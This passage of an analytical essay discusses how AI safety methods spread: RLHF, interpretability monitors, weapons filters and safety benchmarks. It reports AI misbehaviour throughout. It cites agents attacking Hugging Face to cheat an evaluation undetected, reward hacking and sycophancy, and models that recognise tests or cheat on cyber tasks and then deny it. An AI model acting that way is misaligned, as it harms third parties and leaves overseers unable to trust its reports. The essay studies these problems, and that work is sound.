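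Bengio therefore urges them to do the opposite of what Hinton and LeCun did. He argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Joe Benton reached a similar conclusion and left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too serious.

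Safety researchers have serious reasons to stay at AI companies. Bengio grants that employees have far more information and resources than the public. Some experiments are possible only on unreleased models, and someone who understands those models has to build their safeguards. If the most worried researchers left, the companies would probably replace them with less worried ones and continue at nearly the same speed.

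Insiders can also speak with unusual authority. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction, important staff who were still at the company publicly endorsed his warning (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Their support carried weight because they still had something to lose. In Fligstein and McAdam's terms, this came close to a defection among the incumbents.

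These reasons for staying apply however badly a company behaves, because a researcher can always say that they see useful information there or that their replacement would be worse. Anyone who stays for such reasons should probably decide in advance what would be bad enough to make them leave, since Bengio's account of his own past shows how easily a person can keep finding excuses. Bengio is not a neutral adviser, though, because LawZero wants to hire the people he is addressing.

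Leaving an AI company has become easier. Coefficient Giving thinks many company employees could do more good by starting their own projects, and offers to fund them. How much they can do from outside depends heavily on whether they can get access to the companies' systems. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If such arrangements work, access will become a weaker reason for staying, though it is now one of the best.

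### The shocks of 2026

Gaming chips came from an industry that had no interest in neural networks, whereas the AI incidents of 2026 started inside the leading companies. The incidents were therefore not outside shocks in Fligstein and McAdam's sense, though the reactions of governments and the public were.

In the most serious incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, for several days. Benton adds that Anthropic's models had manipulated people on the internet, and says Anthropic avoided a worse incident partly through luck. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and introduced monitoring that adds about 20 percent to its computing needs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Anthropic saw no need to pause. A company will evidently accept a costly safety measure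 after an embarrassing enough failure, even though not all its rivals do the same.

Public interest in AI risk surged after Coxon's resignation and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that groups that favour safety rules became a major source of campaign funds. Leading the Future, a political group that began with more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation, reported no new donations in the third quarter. Hashim and Irwin also say that voters want AI regulation.

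Governments have begun to respond. Hashim and Irwin report that a new White House task force ordered a study of AI risks and a system for reporting incidents. The European Commission has stronger powers under the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2026 it has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover agents that escape during that testing.

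Gaming chips helped neural networks by making the challengers' own method work better, whereas these incidents help safety researchers by making the incumbents' methods look more dangerous and more expensive. The incidents do not provide a reliable way to control an advanced system. Governments may settle for what they can easily check, such as whether a company files its incident reports on time. That could establish a real standard for the whole field, or it could add some paperwork and leave the same companies in charge.

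### Less time to wait

Backpropagation became well known in 1986, and AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Researchers who kept working on neural networks in between had papers rejected and lost students and some funding, but their ideas were just as useful when the hardware arrived. A safety method, by contrast, loses much of its value if it comes after the system it was meant to control.

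Safety researchers therefore have limited time, although nobody knows how much. Coefficient Giving thinks that AI could transform the world within the next few years, and Benton warns that agents smarter than any human may exist within a couple of years. Coefficient Giving argues that money is worth more today than in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. It has simplified its approvals, and recently took 12 days from the first conversation to grant $10 million towards an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. CIFAR, by contrast, reviewed its programmes every five years. Faster decisions leave less time to notice a poor idea, but a review in 2031 may come too late for someone who expects the danger before then.

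Another way to gain time is to change how companies divide their computing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing among customers, capabilities research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces later danger. If the laboratory takes extra computing for safety from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates, but it has more safety knowledge by then. If it takes the computing from capabilities research, new capabilities arrive later and safety knowledge has more time to grow, but the laboratory also spends longer at each dangerous level.

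In Gan's main example, a laboratory working at full speed has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, with the largest share early on, cuts that to 51 percent. An initial risk of 25 percent falls to 14 percent. Rules that also slow capabilities research lower the risk by less than one further percentage point in the model. The exact figures are unreliable because they depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, which is very hard to measure. But the model shows that safety research can make progress without a general pause if a company or regulator is willing to make customers wait.

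Someone who agrees with LeCun that dangerous AI is far off would see little reason for such haste. On that view, patient funding like NCAP's would still make sense, and today's safety researchers may be studying the wrong kind of system. NCAP published its best-known training method two years after it began, its members' students had their first important practical success after five, and AlexNet won after eight. A safety programme that started in 2026 and moved at the same speed would reach those points in 2028, 2031 and 2034.

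## Which safety methods have already entered mainstream machine learning?

Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer and is now a standard step in building chatbots. It spread quickly because it made language models more useful. For the same reason, some safety researchers consider it an advance in capabilities rather than in safety. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, has succeeded more slowly and narrowly. Companies have begun to use some of its tools to catch misuse and misbehaviour, but two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain their models completely.

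### Goals that nobody can write down

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system receives a numerical reward for what it does and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. This works well for video games, which already have scores. But nobody has a formula for measuring how well a robot scrambles an egg, and a robot trained on a bad formula may score highly while making a mess.

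*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train AI systems using people's judgments of their behaviour, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The six researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said this would let reinforcement learning handle many more tasks. They also saw it as a step towards AI systems whose objectives match people's values, a concern for which they cited Stuart Russell, among others. RLHF therefore had both safety and capabilities aims from the start.

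In the experiments for "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), people watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward for training the system. Most tasks took between 15 minutes and five hours of human time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of comparisons. Earlier researchers had tried similar ideas on simpler problems. The advance was to reduce the human judgement required enough to make the method practical for deep learning, since people had to assess less than 1 percent of what the system did.

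Over the next few years, OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models, at first for narrow tasks such as summarising text. Geoffrey Irving, now the head of Resolution, started the team that did this.

### From comparisons to a chatbot

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which simply continued any text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. They worked in three steps:

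1. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The training set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses. A separate network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the responses they preferred.
3. The main model answered about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored its answers. Training made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that came out of the first step.

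A contractor who ranks nine responses settles 36 pairs at once. For each pair, the reward model's error is

loss = −log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*))

Here *r*₁ is the score of the response that the contractor preferred, *r*₂ is the score of the other one, and log is the natural logarithm. The function σ converts the gap between the scores into a probability, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. For example:

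| Score of preferred response | Score of other response | Predicted chance of the contractor's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 2 | 27% | 1.31 |

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the loss. It corrects the last case most strongly, because there the reward model gave the higher score to the response the contractor liked less.

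In the third step, the main model learns to produce responses with a high value of

*r* − β log(*p*/*p*₀)

where *r* is the reward model's score, *p* is the probability that the main model now gives to the response, *p*₀ is the probability it gave before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that β is 0.2 and training has raised a response's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The penalty is 0.2 × log 100, or about 0.9, so a response with a score of 3 is worth only about 2.1. A response that scores 2.5 and is no more likely than before is worth more. The penalty is necessary because the reward model is reliable only for text similar to what people have compared. Without it, training could find strange responses that score highly by mistake.

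InstructGPT's reward model correctly predicted the contractors' choices about 72 percent of the time, though the contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

Contractors preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to responses from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, contractors chose InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT added information that wasn't in the text in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it was no less biased.

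RLHF made the model worse on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and removed much of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step. They also argued that public benchmarks were a poor guide to what customers wanted, because classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent of requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. AlexNet had won on a test its rivals already trusted, but InstructGPT won on requests from OpenAI's own customers, which mattered more to a company selling a product.

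In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained for conversation using RLHF, and competitors soon adopted the method. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls RLHF the tool most associated with rapid progress in post-training, all the training that follows a model's initial learning from web text.

### Rewards from other sources

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, still describe RLHF as the dominant way to align language models with human preferences. But developers have extended it and now often get the training signal from somewhere else:

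| Method | Where the training signal comes from |
|---|---|
| RLHF | A reward model that predicts people's choices |
| Constitutional AI | An AI system's judgements, guided by written principles |
| Direct preference optimisation | The comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model |
| Verifiable rewards | An automatic check, such as a known answer to a mathematics problem |
| Rubrics | An AI judge's scores on a list of criteria |

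Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, comes closest to the original safety motive, because its principles can include honesty and avoiding harm. Developers mostly use verifiable rewards to make models better at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that rubrics depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

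Most of these methods keep RLHF's basic design, which trains a model to earn a reward and penalizes it for drifting from the original model. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) demonstrate one of this design's limits in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded models only for producing an exact quotation from a film. A model that already produced the quotation about 3.5 percent of the time learned to do so reliably after a slow start. A smaller model that produced it only 0.5 percent of the time never learned, because it almost never earned a reward. When the researchers gave partial credit for near misses, models could learn even behaviour they had almost never shown before.

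This limit also matters for safety, because training can't penalise a dangerous act that the model never attempts. A model may therefore behave perfectly in training and still do something harmful in an unfamiliar situation.

### Why RLHF produces flattery

RLHF rewards what people like, which is not always what is true or good for them, and it can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. Suppose a flattering answer and a frank one are equally likely at first, and people prefer the flattering one 60 percent of the time. An accurate reward model will then score the flattering answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. With a drift penalty, the main model does best if it multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If β is 0.2, the flattering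 answer becomes 7.6 times as likely as the frank one, and the model gives it 88 percent of the time.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, partly because so many people noticed that it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. Subtler flattery could persist for much longer, since users would keep rating it highly.

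People also can't reward a correct answer if they can't recognise one. A rater can easily tell whether a summary reads well, but may miss an error in a long proof or a security flaw in a large program. The model then learns to produce work that looks right. Automatic checks help with some of these tasks, but a model can learn to fool those too, which is known as reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) calls it a growing problem in AI agents and gives the attack on Hugging Face as an extreme example, because OpenAI's agents were looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation without getting caught. Christiano and colleagues had hoped in 2017 to prevent such mismatches between a reward and what people want.

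"Human preferences" means the preferences of particular people. InstructGPT learned from about 40 contractors, who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers. During training, those instructions put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. The instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

### Was it a success for safety?

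In 2023, Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. His best argument is that researchers have to build a simple method and see how it fails before they can make progress on harder problems. More ambitious proposals for supervising very capable systems use many of the same parts as RLHF. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Christiano also thought that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway, and that it was not yet very important to companies' profits because imitating good examples worked nearly as well.

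Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF had removed a commercial bottleneck. In his view, it was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion of additional investment into AI and attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was much easier for the public to use. Habryka later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as an example of what happens without RLHF, though that example relied on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

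Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than they first appeared to. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent, and Christiano said he would probably accept that. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought human-level AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to 16. Habryka was more worried that the release had drawn large, less careful companies into the race. Christiano thought the main argument against such work was about safety-minded people helping to train language models at all, rather than about RLHF.

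The InstructGPT results support Habryka on the commercial value of RLHF. Contractors preferred the full InstructGPT model about 73 percent of the time to a model of the same size that had only imitated good responses. RLHF therefore made the model considerably better at giving users what they wanted, which very likely had commercial value. Christiano is probably right that other developers would soon have found RLHF or something similar, since the basic idea was already public and the rewards for a better chatbot were so large.

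It is less clear how much RLHF improved safety. It made models more truthful and easier to direct, and it gave researchers a working method whose failures they could study. It did not prevent the incidents of 2026. Its spread is also weak evidence about whether the machine learning field would accept a safety standard, because developers did not have to give up anything they valued to use it.

### Looking inside the model

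Interpretability research began with more ambitious aims. The vision researchers who adopted AlexNet's methods accepted that they could not fully explain how such networks worked. Many interpretability researchers hoped to explain this by breaking a network into understandable parts and describing how those parts interact.

That goal has proved very difficult. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. The team now recommends trying the simplest methods first, even if that means just reading a model's written reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. His team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates on work that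 could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

The teams' new work is closer to what companies need. Several members of the DeepMind team helped to write *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes how to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model produces as it processes a request. The simplest kind works like an output unit in Rosenblatt's perceptron. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and flags the request if the sum is high enough.

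Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the main model has already calculated. Checking every request with a second, equally capable language model could double the cost of running the service. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes performed about as well as a language model checker at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. A system that combined the two, sending only uncertain cases to the language model, did better than the language model alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. Google now uses probes in publicly available versions of Gemini. However, probes do little to stop attackers who keep adapting their requests.

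Other tools turn activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy describes an activation in ordinary language, and the other tries to reconstruct the original numbers from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction requires a more informative description. Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was in a test but its written output did not mention this. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers had to check their findings by other methods.

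According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence. They are increasingly needed because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes reading their output less useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

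Interpretability has entered practice as a set of monitoring tools, which a company can use without understanding its model as a whole. These tools are useful, but they are a much weaker safeguard than the full explanation many researchers originally wanted.

### Who bears the cost

Companies copy a safety method readily if it improves their product. If it makes the product worse or slower to arrive, they need some other reason to adopt it. In simplified form, a company acting only in its own interest will adopt a method if

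*b* + *a* > *c*

where *b* is what the company gains from a better product, *a* is the reduction in the losses it expects to suffer from accidents, lawsuits and bad publicity, and *c* is the cost, including lost performance and delay. Harm to everyone else counts only if it somehow affects the company.

RLHF had a large commercial benefit. A safety method without that advantage needs outside help to be adopted. Customers can make it more profitable by refusing to buy unsafe systems, and the law can make unsafe systems more costly to developers through fines and liability. An agreement between companies can reduce what each one loses by delaying, because much of that loss comes from rivals who don't wait.

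Filters that block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are a good test of this argument, since they cost money and do nothing for an ordinary customer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's filters added 23 percent to computing costs and blocked 38 of every 10,000 exchanges in ordinary use. Most of those exchanges were presumably harmless.

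Anthropic nevertheless deployed such filters in 2025. Its policy required stronger protection for any model that might significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, and the company could not rule this out for its latest model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that between April and September 2026 the company paid outsiders to look for ways around its biological weapons filters. Google has also added protections against this kind of misuse.

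Companies therefore do sometimes adopt safety measures that make their products worse, contrary to the simplest version of the incentive argument. They may do so partly because some of their people sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe. But *a* is also unusually large, because an attack traced to a chatbot could ruin the company that made it. The same reasoning fits OpenAI's expensive monitoring after the Hugging Face attack, when the danger to the company was no longer hypothetical.

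The filters' later history fits the incentive argument better. The earlier system's use had been limited by the compute it needed and the number of exchanges it blocked, so Anthropic's researchers worked to reduce both. They first built a more robust filter that needed about 50 percent more compute than the earlier one. They then cut its compute by a factor of 40, partly by using probes to screen every exchange and sending only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. If the 23 percent figure is a fair starting point, the final system adds about 1 percent to the compute needed to run the model. It blocked 5 of every 10,000 exchanges in a trial on real traffic. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that got full answers to all eight forbidden questions.

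Safety researchers can therefore do a lot to spread a method by reducing what developers give up to use it, as Ouyang and colleagues also did when they reduced the alignment tax. This works best for safeguards that operate alongside a finished model. It would not help much with a decision to delay a powerful model or stop training it, because most of what a developer loses by waiting is business that goes to competitors, and better engineering can't reduce that loss.

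## Could one measured result win the field over to safety?

AlexNet won over computer vision researchers by scoring much better on a test they already trusted. Some safety researchers hope to repeat this by turning parts of safety into scores that any machine learning researcher can try to improve. The approach suits failures that are common and easy to count, such as AI agents cheating on their tasks, and a striking result on such failures could change what companies do. But the approach is unlikely to win the field over to safety as a whole, because the worst failures are rare, models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and experts often disagree about which safety work is good.

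### Safety as a competition

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, first author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, and Thomas Woodside proposed an approach called Pragmatic AI Safety. They admired how well machine learning researchers solve technical problems despite noisy peer review and a flawed conference system. These researchers replace a distant goal with smaller problems that resemble it, agree on a measure for each, and let many groups compete to improve the score. ImageNet worked this way. Few people needed a program that could recognise ladles, but the methods that did this well were useful for many other tasks. Hendrycks and Woodside thought researchers could tackle honesty, resistance to attack and the detection of unusual behaviour in the same way.

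A good metric lets people work on the same problem without agreeing about much else. Someone who expects superintelligence within five years and someone who finds the idea silly can both try to make a model harder to trick and compare results. Hendrycks and Woodside preferred metrics a computer can calculate, because human raters are slow, expensive and inconsistent.

Benchmarks may also outlast methods. Deep learning made most earlier vision techniques obsolete, so someone worried about AI in 2009 could hardly have invented a safety technique that still works on today's models. But they could have built a useful dataset or trained students who would be professors by now.

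The approach requires safety researchers to show by measurement that their work does not also make AI systems more capable, a condition that neural network researchers never had to meet. RLHF would probably have failed this test. Hendrycks and Woodside also thought that technical work would not be enough without better incentives and a stronger safety culture.

Prize competitions were meant to supply the missing benchmarks. One offered up to $500,000 for benchmark ideas, but its organisers cancelled it, apparently after losing the funding. A later competition, SafeBench, attracted nearly 100 submissions and awarded $250,000 to eight of them in 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

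About half of the winners measure abilities that could be dangerous. Cybench, for example, which the American and British AI safety institutes have both used, consists of 40 professional-level hacking tasks, and BioLP-bench tests whether a model can find errors in biological laboratory protocols. Such tests help a government or company decide how worried to be, but getting the top score on them doesn't make AI safer.

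Other winners are closer to ImageNet. AgentDojo has 97 tasks and more than 600 security tests of whether an AI agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. Poser contains 324 pairs of models. One model in each pair is consistently well behaved and the other only pretends to be, and researchers must tell them apart from their internals. A better score on either benchmark would be real progress on a safety problem.

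### Scores that rise with general ability

A safety benchmark is of little use to safety researchers if every larger model does better on it anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this happens. The title refers to presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety. Hendrycks contributed the idea for the study, so it was partly a check on the kind of research he had called for.

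The study had three main steps:

1. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They combined these into one ability score per model, using the weighted sum that best captures how the models differ. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched.

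With no ties, the measure in the last step is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. Suppose that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8 (80 percent).

The results varied enormously. A positive figure in this table means that more capable models got safer scores:

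| Benchmark | What earns a good score | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
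| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general ability. A company could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as a safety improvement.

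Sometimes the problem lies in the formula. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent sure. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, for which lower is better. For a model that always claims the same confidence *c* and is right a share *a* of the time, a simple version is

Brier score = (*a* − *c*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and assigns 60 percent confidence to its answers is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and assigns 100 percent confidence is overconfident, yet it gets a lower, better score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure based on the first term alone had a 20.1 percent correlation.

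The obvious reply is to choose better benchmarks. Ren and colleagues want researchers to report how strongly scores on each new safety benchmark correlate with general ability. Researchers can also compare one model's scores before and after applying a safety method, so that any gain cannot come from using a larger model. Ren and colleagues doubt that this comparison would remain standard once a benchmark became popular, because researchers who studied damaged images gradually stopped using metrics that controlled for ability. They also complain that Google DeepMind has reported one part of a bias test as a safety result, although the test's creators included that part only for comparison.

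A property that correlates highly with ability in the study may still be important. The correlation suggests that companies will probably improve it without help from safety researchers, though a pattern among the chat models of 2024 may not hold for much stronger ones. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Random numbers would also have a low correlation with ability.

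Later work found less consistent patterns. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents and compared the scores with the models' general knowledge. More knowledgeable models did better at ordinary customer service tasks (correlation of 0.60). The more knowledgeable models behaved worse in fictional scenarios set up to encourage blackmail or leaking secrets (−0.44), but this correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers extended the comparison to 40 models.

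The benchmarks also ranked the same models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, which tests how well models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, it correctly identified only 4 percent of the harmless records. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so a model can score well because it is too incompetent to complete the task.

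R-Judge has a different weakness. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score higher than five of the 21 real models. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe). About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, so the program would have a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.527 × 1/(0.527 + 1), or 0.69.

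These tests measure different behaviours, so they can rank models differently without any of them being wrong. But a developer who wants the "safest" model will choose a different one depending on the benchmark. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety scores also involve a value judgement. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, but someone may reasonably judge it less safe because it can help design a weapon.

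### Failures too rare to count

AlexNet's advantage was easy to detect because both it and its rivals made mistakes so often. Its best-known error rate was 15.3 percent, 10.9 points below the runner-up's. If each system had labelled a separate random set of only 1,000 photographs, the standard error of the difference (its typical variation by chance) would have been

√(0.153 × 0.847/1,000 + 0.262 × 0.738/1,000) ≈ 0.018

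or 1.8 percentage points. Even then, the lead would have been about six standard errors.

The failures that worry safety researchers most may happen once in many thousands of runs. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough clean runs *n* to bring (1 − *p*)ⁿ down to 5 percent, which takes roughly 3/*p* runs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put the cost of running one AI research agent at about $4 an hour. At that price, tests that last an hour each would cost:

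| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed without a failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $1,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $12,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $120,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | $12 million |

If one failure occurs along the way, the third row rises to about 47,000 runs.

Comparing two methods is harder still. Suppose one model fails once in 10,000 runs and another once in 20,000. Each would need about 240,000 runs for the difference to reach two standard errors, and more than two million for it to reach six, as AlexNet's did. A university group could spend its whole budget showing that it had halved a serious risk.

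Testers can provoke failures instead of waiting for them, by attacking a model's safeguards or by putting an agent under pressure and giving it an easy way to cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes attacks that try to extract help with chemical weapons. A single attempt has a 1.4 percent chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 percent chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Testers can measure rates like these with hundreds or thousands of attempts.

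This works well for comparing safeguards against known attacks. It is less helpful for estimating how often a model will cause harm in ordinary use, because that also depends on how often the dangerous situation arises. Testers must also think of a situation before they can test it, and Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time. At their price, 30,000 two-day runs would cost nearly $6 million. Statistical methods for estimating rare risks, such as those Bei Jiang is working on with CIFAR's support, may reduce the number of runs needed.

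### Models that notice the test

AlexNet had no way to distinguish a test photograph from any other. Today's language models sometimes recognise a test from its wording or from details that seem artificial, and their output does not always show this, as Anthropic found when it examined Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will score too well.

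Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 percent of ordinary runs but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its test runs, testers will measure a failure rate of 2 percent. If further training raises its recognition rate to 90 percent, the measured rate will fall to 0.4 percent. That is an 80 percent reduction, almost twice AlexNet's improvement on the runner-up, but the model still misbehaves in 4 percent of ordinary runs. Competition could make this worse, since a team that tries hundreds of training methods and keeps the one with the best score may be selecting for models that recognise tests.

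Researchers can make tests more realistic, keep them secret, or base them on records of real use. They can also separately measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made a model more aware of being evaluated. This rule is sensible, but it depends on how well awareness is measured, and a model may recognize a test without showing it.

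Bad results remain informative because models still misbehave in tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated. The models had to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. Cheating included looking up the answer online and attacking systems outside the task. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the tests, gives cheating rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. Most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked, and reading their written reasoning did not reveal every case.

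The institute's researchers could use these results to find and fix problems, whether or not the models recognized that they were being tested. A rate of zero would have been much harder to interpret. Test recognition therefore weakens claims that a model is safe more than it weakens claims that a model is unsafe, and a result that won the field over to a safety method would have to be a claim that a model is safe.

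### Does safety have an agreed judge?

ImageNet's organisers could pick a winner by checking answers against labels. Safety research often has no such labels, because much of it concerns future systems or asks whether a model intends to deceive. Researchers then have to rely on expert judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much experts agree.

Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write proposals for safety research and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers considered each group of proposals. They scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. To estimate agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, so that agreement reached by persuading a partner would not count.

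Before the discussions, the researchers agreed about 53 percent of the time, close to chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent, counting only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. The final benchmark also leaves out pairs of proposals whose scores differed by less than two points. On the remaining 92 pairs, estimated human agreement was 77 percent. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60 percent of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error was about ten points either way, so the model may have done little better than chance.

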